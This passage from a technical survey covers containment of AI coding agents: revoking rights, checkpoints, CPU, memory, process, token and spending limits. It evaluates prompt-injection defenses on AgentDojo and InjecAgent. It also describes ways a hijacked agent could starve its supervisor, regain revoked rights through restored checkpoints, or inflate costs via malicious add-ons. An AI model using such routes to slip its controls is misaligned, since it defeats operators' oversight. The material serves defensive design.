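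Individual rights can have their own thresholds. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, and by the formula it would then need 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. This could be too strict for a coding agent, because an honest agent may try several paths before it learns which ones it can use. An attacker could also stop the work by planting text that leads the agent to make three forbidden requests. An attacker who uses only permitted actions might never lower the score.

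Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied the starting score, the rates and the thresholds across 23 settings. The agent ended up in the sandbox after one to ten suspicious outcomes, depending on the setting. AgentCap never blocked the legitimate request in each trial, but one per trial is too few to measure false alarms.

They also tested the whole system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions.

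| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed, without and with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 3.1 percentage points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 7.2 percentage points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 11.7 percentage points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 5.9 percentage points |

These reductions are large, but each figure comes from a single run. The figures also reflect everything AgentCap does, including its checks on where arguments come from and which rights an agent may hold together. No run turned off only the trust score, so it is unclear how much withdrawing rights contributed. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were meant only to make the model write certain text, which no check on tools can stop.

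### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation affects only future actions. After PORTICO revokes access to a file, any text the agent has already read remains in the model's context, and the agent can still copy it into the pull request. If the agent has read a password, the operator has to change it at the service that accepts it.

An agent can't unread sensitive data, so it helps to remove its means of sending data out before it reads any. Silverlock's design does this with a rule called the Trust Ratchet. An operator declares in advance which data is sensitive and which rights the agent loses on reading it. When the agent requests such data, the system removes those rights and closes or rechecks open connections. It releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. The agent does not regain the rights during that task. For example, if the bug-fixing agent had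 to read a crash report containing customer details, it could first lose its connection to the package mirror. It would still need a channel for delivering its fix, and even a narrow channel could leak those details.

Revoking a capability does not undo what the agent has already done with it. Tallam proposes pairing each action with another that reverses it, an approach database designers call a saga. The operator could pair opening a pull request with closing it, or creating a branch with deleting it. But closing a pull request does not recall the notification emails, and deleting a branch does not remove copies that colleagues have already downloaded. Tallam therefore sorts actions into fully reversible, partly reversible and irreversible, and requires explicit permission for the irreversible ones.

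### Copies and checkpoints

Many runtimes save checkpoints so that a long task can resume after a crash. If a checkpoint includes the agent's list of rights, restoring it can bring back rights that the operator has since revoked. This can happen in Tallam's architecture, which records each narrowing of an agent's rights as a step in a chain. A rollback restores an earlier version of the chain, possibly without that step. The design requires an audit record of every such change, but the record does not stop removed rights from returning. Expired rights stay expired because the system checks their expiry times against the current time.

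The operator should therefore keep the current state of every grant somewhere that restoring a checkpoint cannot change. The saved agent would contain only handles, and the enforcement layer would look each one up when the agent resumed. PORTICO's handles would work here because they have no effect without the server's record. But if the operator saved a whole virtual machine with the monitor inside it, restoring the machine would also restore the old period numbers, and revoked handles would work again. It would also restore old counts of past uses, so an agent that had already opened its one permitted pull request could open another.

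Copying a running agent so that two versions can try different fixes gives both copies the same handles. If the enforcement layer cannot tell the copies apart, it cannot revoke one copy's rights without revoking the other's. AgentKernel gives each concurrent thread its own short-lived token and each sub-agent its own card. An operator can likewise treat every copy as a new sub-agent and give it a separate grant no larger than the original's current rights. Only one copy should receive a single-use right, such as opening the pull request, and the copies must share the task's remaining budget.

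Restored memory needs checking even when the rights are correct, because it may hold sensitive data or planted instructions from before the checkpoint. Silverlock's design examines restored memory before it enables the agent's credentials, tools or network access. If it cannot classify the contents, the task starts with restricted rights or does not start.

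## Limiting CPU time

A WebAssembly module with no imports can call nothing outside itself, but it can contain a loop that never ends. If a host program calls a function that enters such a loop, the calling thread (a stream of instructions that the kernel can schedule) is stuck until something else stops it. An operator would not see this problem in a graph of capabilities, because none of the arrows represent processor time.

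A coding agent can use up all the CPU time by accident, for example by writing a test whose loop has the wrong exit condition. An attacker might do it on purpose to keep the agent's supervisor program from running, so that it cannot revoke a grant or stop a task.

### How a busy thread starves the others

Linux, macOS and seL4 all schedule threads preemptively, which means a hardware timer interrupts the running program and the kernel decides what runs next. An endless loop in one thread therefore does not by itself freeze the machine. It could under cooperative scheduling, where a running program keeps the processor until it gives it up.

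Many agent runtimes schedule agents cooperatively in a single thread. In Python's asyncio library, for instance, each task runs until it waits for something, such as a reply from the model. If a tool starts a long calculation in that thread, every other agent in the runtime stops. A timeout in the same thread doesn't help, because the code that enforces it can't run until the calculation finishes. Time limits therefore have to be enforced by something the agent's work cannot block, such as the kernel.

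Preemption lets the kernel choose which thread runs next, but the kernel can choose the same thread again. If it always picks the highest-priority thread that is ready, as seL4 does, a busy thread with the highest priority gets the processor back after every interruption. The operator could give the supervisor the highest priority, but then a fault in the supervisor could starve every other thread of CPU time.

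Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, trace the problem to systems that use priority to express both how soon a thread must run and how much its failure matters. In their example of a drone, the network driver needs a high priority because it has to react quickly, although a lost packet does little harm. Flight control might need only 2 ms of processor time ten times a second, but not getting it could be catastrophic. The driver must be able to interrupt flight control, but something must limit how long it can do so.

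Linux gives each ordinary thread a weight and divides processor time in proportion to the weights. Each thread's share also depends on how the operator groups the threads. Suppose 99 agent threads and one supervisor thread, all busy and of equal weight, share one group on one processor. The supervisor gets 1/100 of the time, or 1%. If the operator puts the agents in one control group and the supervisor in another of equal weight, Linux first divides the time between the groups. The supervisor can then use 50%, and each agent thread gets about 0.5%.

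The 1% case is easy to create by accident because a new Linux process starts in its parent's group. If one launcher starts both the supervisor and the agents, they all share a group unless the launcher moves them. Once the agents have their own group, starting more threads doesn't get them more CPU time, because the threads only divide the agents' half. But weights are relative, so a third busy group of equal weight would cut the supervisor's share to a third, and a fixed amount of time requires a different mechanism.

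### Time as something to grant

Designers of capability systems began treating processor time as a granted resource decades ago. In the capability system KeyKOS, a program needed a meter to run, and it could run only for the amount of time the meter held. Lyons and colleagues point out that a meter did not guarantee when the program would get that time. This is fine for a long calculation, but a supervisor is useless if it gets its 10 ms of processor time an hour late.

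EROS combined capabilities with processor capacity reserves, an idea from an earlier system, Real-Time Mach. A reserve set aside processor time for its holder. The scheduler first ran threads whose reserves had time left, then threads with an empty reserve or none. A program granted no reserve could therefore still use whatever time remained.

In the standard version of seL4, capabilities also do not control how much CPU time a thread uses. Each thread has a priority and a time slice. A newer version, MCS (short for "mixed-criticality systems"), replaces the time slice with a capability for a scheduling context.

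A scheduling context has a budget C and a period T, where C is no larger than T. A thread that uses it may run for at most C in any stretch of length T, so its largest share of one processor core is

U = C / T

A context with C = 20 ms and T = 100 ms allows 20% of a core. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) gives the example of a network driver that may use 2 µs in every 10 µs, which is also 20%, but in much shorter bursts. A short period limits how long other threads wait but requires more frequent switching.

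A thread cannot run if it has no scheduling context or if its context has a budget of zero. On this version of seL4, an agent created with no capabilities therefore has no processor time. The launcher has to grant it time, just as it grants access to a file.

### What happens when the budget runs out

When a thread has used its budget, the kernel removes it from the queue of runnable threads until some of the budget returns. Each amount of time the thread uses becomes available again one period after the thread began using it. The following timeline shows an agent with a budget of 20 ms and a period of 100 ms.

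| Time | What the agent does | Budget left at the end | Budget due to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Runs, then waits for the model | 15 ms | 5 ms at 100 ms |
| 50–65 ms | Runs until the budget is gone | 0 ms | 5 ms at 100 ms, 15 ms at 150 ms |
| 65–100 ms | Is ready to run, but the kernel keeps it waiting | 0 ms | 5 ms at 100 ms, 15 ms at 150 ms |
| 100–105 ms | Runs on the 5 ms that has returned | 0 ms | 15 ms at 150 ms, 5 ms at 200 ms |

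The agent runs for at most 20 ms in any 100 ms window. A simpler scheme would refill the whole budget at 0, 100 and 200 ms. An agent could then wait until 80 ms, use its 20 ms, receive a new budget at 100 ms and run until 120 ms, which is 40 ms in a row.

seL4's *MCS Extensions* tutorial states that a context has room to record two of these returns by default, and that a thread that stops and starts more often loses the rest of its budget until the next period. An agent that constantly pauses to wait for files or the model could therefore get less than its nominal 20%. The operator can allow more records per context, but this uses more memory and slows scheduling somewhat.

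A long test run that exhausts its CPU budget may only be busy, whereas a small program that should finish in 1 ms has probably gone wrong. The kernel leaves the response to a timeout handler, a separate thread that the operator can assign to receive a message when the budget expires. If it holds the necessary capabilities, the handler can suspend the exhausted thread, restart it or extend its budget. Without a handler, the exhausted thread waits.

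### Who may set a budget

Any program that has free memory to give the kernel can create a scheduling context, but the new context has a budget of zero. Setting the budget requires another capability, sched_control, and there is one for each processor core. The launcher or a small resource manager should hold these capabilities, since an agent with sched_control for a core could give itself all of that core's time.

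The operator also has to control priorities, because a thread with a budget may still get little CPU time if other threads always run first. To change a thread's priority in seL4, a program must present a capability for a thread that authorises the change. The new priority cannot exceed the maximum set for the authorising thread. Lyons and colleagues designed the kernel not to use the caller's own maximum automatically, so that an agent cannot trick a privileged manager into misusing its authority (the confused deputy problem).

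### Checking that the budgets fit

A budget limits how much CPU time a thread can use, but doesn't guarantee that the thread will get that much. The kernel doesn't check whether the budgets on a core add up to more than 100%, so the operator must. Lyons and colleagues left this check out deliberately, because critical programs often reserve far more time than they normally use, and an operator may want to let other work use the difference.

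Suppose three agents share a core with a supervisor. The agents have higher priority because they must answer network messages within a few milliseconds, while the supervisor needs 10 ms of processor time within 100 ms of becoming ready. Each agent has 20 ms per 100 ms. In the worst case, all three become busy just as the supervisor does:

3 × 20 ms + 10 ms = 70 ms

The supervisor waits 60 ms, runs for 10 ms and finishes with 30 ms to spare, however the agents behave. Five agents could take all of every 100 ms (5 × 20 ms), and the supervisor might never run. The kernel would accept both configurations. To run five agents safely, the operator could lower each agent's budget to 16 ms, which leaves the supervisor 20 ms.

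The supervisor could also miss its deadline if all three agents' budgets refilled together at fixed times. The agents could then run for the last 60 ms of one period and the first 60 ms of the next. A supervisor that became ready at the start of that stretch would wait 120 ms, even though each agent had kept to 20 ms per period.

Adding up shares is enough in this example because every thread has the same period. With different periods, a low-priority thread can miss its deadline before the total reaches 100%. If threads with shorter periods have higher priority, any number of threads will meet all their deadlines as long as the total stays below about 69%, a standard result that Lyons and colleagues cite. Some combinations above that figure also work, but the operator has to check them individually.

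### Lending time to a shared server

Agents also use CPU time indirectly. Suppose several agents and the supervisor use one encryption service. If the service has its own CPU budget, its work does not count against the agents' shares. An agent with a 1% share could then send it an endless series of large requests and use up the service's time as well as its own.

seL4 lets the service run on borrowed time instead. When an agent calls the service, its scheduling context moves to the service, and returns when the service replies. Lyons and colleagues call a service with no context of its own a passive server. It can run only while a client is paying, and if it calls another passive server, the same context moves on again.

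A service that runs on a client's CPU budget can exhaust that budget partway through a request. An agent could cause this deliberately by calling the service with almost no budget left. The service would then stop until the agent's budget was replenished, and the supervisor's request would have to wait. The supervisor would therefore depend on every other client having enough time, which separate budgets are supposed to prevent.

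The service's timeout handler can prevent this by abandoning the agent's request and restoring the service to its last consistent state, or by lending a one-off emergency budget so that the request can finish. Lyons and colleagues favour dropping the request of the client that ran out. Some other systems instead use the next queued client's CPU time to finish the work, so an honest client loses time because of a dishonest one.

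Lyons and colleagues tested the method on a passive encryption service with two clients whose budgets were too small for their requests. The service kept two buffers, one of which always held consistent data. When a client's budget ran out, the handler went back to that buffer and told the client how much of its data the service had encrypted. This took at most about 5 µs on a desktop Intel processor and at most about 25 µs on a small Arm board. These times don't include restoring more complicated state, such as a half-finished database update. The method works only if the service can be restored at any moment, which its designer has to plan for.

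### What the controls cost and whether they work

Lyons and colleagues compared the MCS kernel with the standard one on both machines. The following figures are in processor cycles, with the standard kernel first.

| Kernel operation | Intel desktop | Arm board |
|---|---|---|
| Call a service | 448, 455 | 288, 350 |
| Reply and wait for the next request | 431, 450 | 313, 339 |
| Respond to a hardware interrupt | 1,144, 1,245 | 1,604, 1,813 |
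| Wake a higher-priority thread and switch to it | 1,512, 2,100 | 1,910, 2,778 |

The last operation became 38% slower on Intel and 45% slower on Arm, mainly because the kernel has to read the clock and reset the timer to enforce budgets. Most programs spend little time on this operation compared with their other work. The database Redis handled 138,500 operations a second on the MCS kernel and 138,700 on the standard one, with both kernels delivering interrupts the same way.

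The researchers' isolation test resembles running an agent in a virtual machine. They ran Linux in a high-priority virtual machine and started a command inside it that uses all the processor time it can get. A lower-priority program outside the virtual machine had to answer 10,000 network packets a second. They gave Linux budgets ranging from 1 to 10 ms of processor time in every 10 ms. For budgets up to 9 ms, the longest packet delay matched the budget, as expected if a packet sometimes arrives just as Linux starts using its full budget. When Linux had all 10 ms, the other program missed its deadlines.

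In another test, a busy thread ran at a higher priority than Redis, and Redis's speed stayed proportional to the CPU time left over. Two clients of the encryption service also got throughput in proportion to their budgets when the processor was the bottleneck.

These results are good evidence that the kernel enforces budgets against a program that simply keeps running. However, the mechanism's developers ran the tests themselves, and no one tried to defeat it. Most of the experiments used a single core. Each scheduling context applies to one core, so budgets have to be calculated separately for each core. An agent with four threads on four cores, each with a 20% context, can use the equivalent of 80% of one core in total.

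### What has been proved by 2026

The code that enforces these budgets had no completed correctness proof until 2026. In March 2026, Heiser expected verification to finish in 2027, and seL4's *Development Roadmap* listed the proof about the C code for the third quarter of 2027. But the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* later announced that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, had proved the functional correctness of the MCS kernel on RISC-V. Proofcraft will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm.

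This proof that the C code matches its specification covers how the kernel counts and returns budget. It does not by itself establish that a supervisor will meet its deadlines, because that also depends on the budgets, priorities and programs. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a general framework for reasoning about whether deadlines are met as a goal for further research.

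The security proofs for the MCS version of the kernel are also unfinished. The foundation reports that Proofcraft has finished the integrity and confidentiality proofs for 64-bit Arm, which the list of verified configurations had shown as incomplete. But those proofs must be for the standard kernel, since the correctness proof of the MCS version does not yet cover that architecture. For now, an operator can choose between a kernel with fuller security proofs and one that limits processor time.

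Timing guarantees also depend on knowing the kernel's longest possible running time. seL4 finishes most kernel operations without interruption, so a thread can overrun its budget by however long an operation takes. The MCS kernel therefore starts an operation only if the thread has enough budget left to complete it, with a margin of twice the kernel's longest possible running time. That maximum has to be calculated for each type of processor. *OS Perspective of MCS Safety* (Heiser, 2026) says the original calculation covered 32-bit Arm processors and was done before scheduling contexts existed. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) presents a new calculation for the MCS kernel on 64-bit RISC-V.

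The code that combines budgets with virtual machines has also had at least one fault, a missing check on Arm that the 2026 release notes for seL4 version 16.0.0 list as fixed. An operator would use this code to give a Linux virtual machine a budget, but how serious the fault was is unclear from the notes.

### Passing time on to sub-agents

A coding agent that can read a repository can give a sub-agent read access to one directory, but processor time is harder to divide. Vanga, Cerqueira and colleagues point out in *FlaRe* that one page of memory is usually as good as another, but two programs that both need the processor immediately cannot both have it, even if it is idle for the rest of the day.

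For example, suppose two alarm handlers each need 10 ms of work within 10 ms of an alarm, and each alarm occurs at most once a second. Together they use only 2% of the processor. If both alarms sound at once, though, 20 ms of work falls due within 10 ms. The test that Vanga and colleagues use detects this by calculating how much work can fall due in a stretch of length t. For a task that needs e of processor time within d of its start, and starts at most once every p, the demand is

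D(t) = max(0, ⌊(t − d)/p⌋ + 1) × e

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the processor always runs the task with the nearest deadline, the tasks all meet their deadlines exactly when their shares total no more than 100% and their demands never exceed t for any t. For each alarm handler, D(10 ms) is 10 ms. The sum is 20 ms, so the pair fails.

FlaRe applies this test to capabilities. A capability for time limits how much processor time its holder may demand over intervals of every length. The holder can divide it among sub-agents as long as their combined demand stays within the original limit for every interval length. This attenuates the capability without wasting processor time. Vanga and colleagues built prototypes on seL4 and on a research version of Linux and report negligible overhead. The MCS kernel did not adopt this scheme, so an agent on seL4 that wanted to divide its 20 ms would have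 to ask a manager that holds sched_control.

*Temporal Capabilities*, by Gadepalli, Gifford and colleagues, describes another approach, built for the Composite operating system. A temporal capability, or TCap, holds a fixed number of processor cycles that the kernel never refills. A holder that passes b cycles to a sub-agent has b fewer left for itself. All time originally comes from Chronos, a trusted program with an unlimited supply. In the simplest arrangement, Chronos repeatedly gives one subsystem 3 ms and another 5 ms, so each can rely on its amount in every 8 ms.

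Each TCap also records the priority that every scheduler along the chain assigned to its time. A thread using one TCap's time can interrupt a thread using another's only if no scheduler involved ranks the first TCap's time lower. When a TCap combines time from two sources, it takes the lower of the two priorities that each scheduler assigned. If a hostile agent shared a TCap with the supervisor at some service, the agent could lower the priority of the supervisor's time by adding a few low-priority cycles. Gadepalli and colleagues recommend separate TCaps for clients that need isolation from each other.

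Nobody can revoke time already passed on through a TCap. Gadepalli and colleagues designed TCaps this way so that a recipient can rely on the time it has received, even from someone it distrusts. The launcher can limit the damage by granting time in small amounts. If it gives an agent 20 ms at a time and the agent turns hostile, the launcher loses at most 20 ms before it stops granting more. In seL4, by contrast, a manager can detach a thread from its scheduling context at any moment, which stops the thread.

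Gadepalli and colleagues report that TCaps met the deadlines of a time-critical system while keeping throughput high for ordinary work. In the same setup, priorities and carefully chosen fixed budgets each failed at one of these goals. The difficult part was a shared virtual machine that handled input and output for the others. A fixed budget for this machine is either too small for heavy traffic or large enough to disturb the critical system. With TCaps, each client instead sends CPU time with its request.

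### Linux quotas

Most operators will use Linux, where the closest equivalent is a control group's cpu.max setting. It contains a quota and a period in microseconds, so "20000 100000" allows a group 20 ms of processor time per 100 ms. Once the group has used its quota, Linux pauses all its ordinary threads until the next period. A subgroup cannot use more than the groups above it allow, so an agent cannot escape its limit by creating subgroups for its sub-agents.

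The setting differs from a scheduling context in two ways. A new group has no quota of its own until someone sets one, so an agent that starts with no access to files or the network can still use all the machine's processor time. The operator must also keep the agent from changing the setting, for instance by denying it write access to the files that control its group.

The quota covers all cores together. A group with a quota of 100 ms per 100 ms period can use one core continuously, but 64 busy threads on 64 cores would use up the quota in under 2 ms and then wait for the rest of the period. A supervisor in the same group would stop too, which is another reason to put it in its own group. Linux also refills quotas at fixed intervals, so a group can sometimes use two quotas back to back.

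On Linux, an agent's CPU quota does not cover the time that other services use to handle its requests. If the agent sends CPU-intensive queries to a database in another control group, the time counts against the database's group. Some kernel work that the agent causes, such as handling network traffic, is also not counted against its quota. The quota does not cover threads with a real-time scheduling policy either, and these run ahead of ordinary threads, so the sandbox should deny the agent permission to select such a policy.

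### Fuel and epochs in WebAssembly

A kernel quota limits the CPU time of the thread that runs a WebAssembly module, but the module can still loop forever at a reduced speed, so the host program needs a way to regain control of the thread. Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, offers two methods, both off by default.

The host gives the module a number of units of fuel, and most instructions use one unit. The runtime adds code to the module to count the units used. When the fuel runs out, the module stops with an error, or pauses so that the host can run something else and supply more. The same module with the same inputs and fuel stops at the same instruction every time, which makes failures easy to reproduce. The counting slows the module down.

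With epochs, the host increments a shared counter at intervals, say every 10 ms. The module's compiled code checks the counter whenever it enters a function or repeats a loop, and stops or pauses when the counter reaches a deadline. This slows the module less than counting instructions does, but the stopping point varies from run to run. Because the counter tracks elapsed time, a module that has been waiting for a busy processor can reach its deadline after doing little work.

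Epochs rely on something to increase the counter, usually another thread in the host. If 99 busy threads starve that thread, the deadlines arrive late, so it needs the same protection as any other supervisor. Fuel avoids this problem because it runs out without help from another thread.

Both methods limit only the module's own code. If a module calls a host function that searches a huge file, the search uses no fuel and does not check the epoch. The host function needs its own limit. Otherwise, the module can use the host's time through it, much as a client on seL4 can use the time of a service that has its own budget. Neither method limits the time spent compiling a module, so a host that accepts modules written by an agent should also limit their size.

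| Mechanism | What the operator grants | What a new program gets without a grant | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 scheduling context | A share of one core, within a set period | No time | The thread waits, and a handler may step in |
| TCap | A fixed number of cycles | No time | The program stops until someone gives it more |
| Linux cpu.max | A quota per period for a whole group | No limit of its own | The group's ordinary threads pause until the next period |
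| WebAssembly fuel | A number of instructions, roughly | No limit | The module stops or pauses |
| WebAssembly epochs | A deadline on the host's counter | No limit | The module stops or pauses |

### Limiting the bug-fixing agent

The manifest for the bug fix allows the test runner 30 minutes of processor time. This limits the total, as fuel does, whereas a quota such as cpu.max limits only the rate. An agent limited to 20% of a core could use at most 24 minutes of processor time in its two-hour task, so it would never reach the total, but its tests would run slowly. With two full cores, it could use all 30 minutes of processor time in 15 minutes of elapsed time.

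The operator can enforce both limits from outside the virtual machine. Each of the machine's virtual processors is an ordinary thread on the host, so the operator can put the whole machine in one control group and limit it to two cores by setting cpu.max to "200000 100000". The supervisor, the proxy and the gateway go in a second group with enough weight to run promptly. The supervisor regularly reads how much processor time the first group has used and stops the machine at 30 minutes. This total includes both the tests and the agent's other commands, because the host cannot measure them separately, so the operator may want to set the time limit slightly higher.

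## Limiting memory, processes, tokens and money

A thread that uses up its processor budget gets more in the next period. Memory, disk space and process slots do not renew this way, because a program keeps what it has taken until it gives it back or somebody stops the program. Spent model tokens and money do not come back. The operator therefore has to limit how much of each an agent may take in total, as well as how fast.

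An agent needs these limits as well as capabilities, which determine what it may do but not how much. With a budget of $100 but no capability for a payment service, the bug-fixing agent cannot pay anyone. If it has a capability to open pull requests but no limit on their number, it could open a thousand. The enforcement layer has to check both the capability and the limit before an action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) makes these checks separate steps in the sequence that every tool call follows. Current agents tend to lack the check on limits. Li and colleagues judged all six resource-accounting mechanisms on their textbook checklist to be missing.

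### How much memory coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup* (February 2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured the computing resources that coding agents use. They ran Claude Code on 111 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software engineering problems, with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor. They then ran 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the cloud, for 144 runs in total. Each run had its own container with no resource limits.

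The model's reasoning took 40–45% of the time, and operating system work took the other 55–60%. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total, and running tools took 13–24%. Start-up took this long partly because the container images were 2.9 to 17.3 GB and the container software had to adjust file ownership in each one. Keeping containers ready in advance should reduce the start-up share.

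Memory, rather than processor time, limited how many agents could share the machine. The agents used 13.2% of one core on average with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. An agent running no tools needed about 185 MB of memory, but a test run or package installation could raise this to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. That ratio comes from a single run, so it is closer to a worst case than to typical behaviour.

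Suppose ten agents average 300 MB each and all have this extreme ratio. On average they need 10 × 300 MB, or 3 GB. If they all peak together they need

10 × 300 MB × 15.4 ≈ 46 GB

Most of the memory in a 46 GB machine would sit idle nearly all the time, while a 3 GB machine would run out at the first large test run. Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time. At 2%, if agents peak independently, three or more peak together only about 0.09% of the time. About 12 GB would cover two agents at their peak and the other eight at their average. But 0.09% of a day is still more than a minute, and agents don't peak independently if a schedule starts all their tests at once. An attacker who controlled several agents could also make them peak together. The operator therefore needs a rule for what happens when memory runs out.

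Past runs do not reliably predict how much memory or time a particular task will need. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks. One task, run three times, took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced a different solution each time. The number of tokens the model wrote had almost no correlation with peak memory (−0.14), so a token budget does not indirectly limit memory.

### Stopping, slowing or telling the agent

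A Linux control group has two memory limits, memory.max and memory.high. An operator can also tell the agent that it is using too much memory.

| Response | What happens at the limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit (memory.max) | The kernel kills a process if it cannot free enough memory | The killed process may be the agent's runtime, which loses the conversation so far |
| Throttling (memory.high) | The kernel slows the group down while it tries to free memory | A program that really needs more memory may crawl, and keeps what it already holds |
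| Feedback | The agent receives a message about its memory use and can try a smaller step | A hijacked agent can ignore the message |

AgentCgroup combines all three. A wrapper around the command shell puts each command in its own control group inside the agent's group, so a limit can apply to a test run without affecting the agent's runtime. When memory runs short, a small program inside the kernel slows low-priority commands, and freezes them if that is not enough. A monitoring program outside the kernel would take tens of milliseconds to respond, and a burst may exhaust the memory in that time.

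If the kernel still has to kill a command, the wrapper adds a note to the command's error output that gives its peak memory use and suggests reducing its scope. The coding agent might then run one test file instead of the whole suite. The agent can also declare, before running a command, that it expects to need a lot of memory. This should only move memory around within the agent's total, since a hijacked agent could declare a high need every time.

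Zheng and colleagues tested a prototype of AgentCgroup by replaying three recorded memory traces simultaneously at 50 times their original speed. With 1,100 MB available for about 1,233 MB of demand and no controls, the kernel killed one of the three processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. With 1,300 MB available, AgentCgroup reduced the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority process's memory requests from 71 to 50 ms.

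This is reasonable evidence that throttling can replace killing when the shortage is brief. But a replayed trace requests the same memory whatever feedback it receives, so the experiment doesn't test whether a live agent would respond by choosing a smaller step. It also used three cooperative traces, which can't show how the controls handle an attack. The prototype needs kernel changes that Linux developers were still reviewing. A sensible operator would use throttling and feedback for ordinary bursts but keep a hard limit on each agent's whole group, because only the hard limit works against an agent that won't cooperate.

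### Processes and disk space

A program can start two copies of itself, each of which starts two more. After 20 rounds there are over a million processes, and the machine may be unable to start another process to stop them. The control group setting pids.max limits the number of processes and threads in a group and its subgroups. Like the processor quota, it is unlimited by default. To end a task, the supervisor should use cgroup.kill, which kills everything in the group, including processes that are just starting. If the supervisor killed processes one at a time, new ones could appear faster than it removed them.

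The simplest way to limit disk space is a virtual disk of fixed size. This also limits the number of files, which matters because a file system can run out of file entries before it runs out of space. Temporary directories that Linux keeps in memory count towards the memory limit instead. An agent that makes millions of forbidden requests could also fill the disk with records of refusals in the enforcement layer's log. The log should therefore be on separate storage, and the agent's request rate should be limited.

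### What tokens cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors charge for both input and output tokens. An operating system does not count tokens. Sharma and Shah point out that an agent can look idle to the operating system while it uses the model without limit.

The number of tokens grows faster than the conversation, because the runtime sends the whole list of messages again at every step. If each step adds d tokens to the list, the total input over n steps is

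d × (1 + 2 + … + n) = d × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent resends the whole list every time, the list has only 100,000 tokens after 50 steps, but the agent has sent 2.55 million in total. That exceeds the two-million limit in the bug fix's manifest. Many vendors charge less for repeated text, which lowers the bill but not the token count.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, mostly from public bug reports. The largest loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Khan found no case in which a limit prevented the overrun before a user had paid, but people rarely file a bug report when a limit works. The incidents show that overruns recur across many products, but Khan does not use them to estimate how common overruns are.

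Attackers can make the bill much larger. *SkillBloat* (2026) tested malicious add-ons for coding agents on four combinations of agent and model. The most effective add-ons multiplied token use by 5.4 to 10.2 on average, and by 76 on one task. The cost of a very simple task in Codex rose from $0.21 to $5.41. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a hostile tool server multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. Both attacks were designed to maximise cost, so ordinary failures should cost less. Both also aimed to let the agent finish its task, so a correct result is not evidence that the bill is normal. Simple limits on output length reduced the increase in *SkillBloat* but sometimes stopped the agent from completing its work.

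### Reserving before spending

Many tools add up an agent's costs after each call and stop the agent once the total passes the limit. The last call can therefore push the total past the limit by any amount. Limiting the number of steps is worse, since steps differ so much in price. In one of Khan's tests, agents with only a step limit spent up to 1,395% of the intended maximum.

Parallel calls can also exceed a spending limit. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared limit of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each made a call that cost 23. All three checked the balance before any recorded a cost, so all three went ahead and spent 69 in total. This happened in all 30 trials. When each sub-agent had to reserve the money first, and a lock let only one do so at a time, the total never passed 60. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate how the overspending happens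 but don't measure how often it occurs.

The safe procedure has four steps:

1. The enforcement layer works out the most the call could cost, from the size of the input and the maximum length of the output.
2. It subtracts this amount from the balance in one indivisible step, or refuses the call if the balance is too small.
3. It sends the call, with the output limit set so that the vendor enforces it.
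4. When the bill arrives, it records the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation.

If the budget is in money, the remaining balance can determine the output limit. *MeterRouter* (2026) does this before each call, and also rules out models that the agent can no longer afford. For example, an agent might have $0.50 left and 50,000 tokens to send. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.15, which leaves $0.35 for at most 23,333 output tokens.

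Reserving the maximum also ties up money that the agent will not spend. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. In the experiment with the lock, each reservation was 31 units, so only one sub-agent could start, although the actual cost of two calls would have fitted within the 60-unit limit. Counting the input tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Models that reason before they answer can still exceed the reservation, because some vendors bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover. For these models, the operator also needs to use the vendor's limit on reasoning.

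### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent can give a sub-agent read access to a directory and keep its own access, but if it gives away 1,000 tokens, it must have 1,000 fewer. Restricting each copy of a credential is therefore not enough to limit the total. If a credential allows its holder to spend $50, three sub-agents with copies could spend $150 unless they all draw on a single balance.

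The rule is that an agent's own spending and the budgets it gives its children must together fit within its own budget. For an agent A with budget B(A) and own spending c(A),

c(A) + ΣB(child) ≤ B(A)

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that this rule keeps the whole tree within the first agent's budget. An agent with no children can spend only its own budget. If each child's subtree stays within that child's budget, the rule keeps the parent's subtree within the parent's budget, and so on up to the first agent.

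In the following example, the coding agent has 100,000 tokens and three sub-agents: A writes a test, B investigates the bug and C updates the documentation. The figures are in thousands of tokens.

| Event | Parent | A | B | C | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The parent gives each child 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| A reserves 9 for a call | 25 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
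| A's call uses 7.6, and 1.4 returns to A | 25 | 17.4 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 7.6 |
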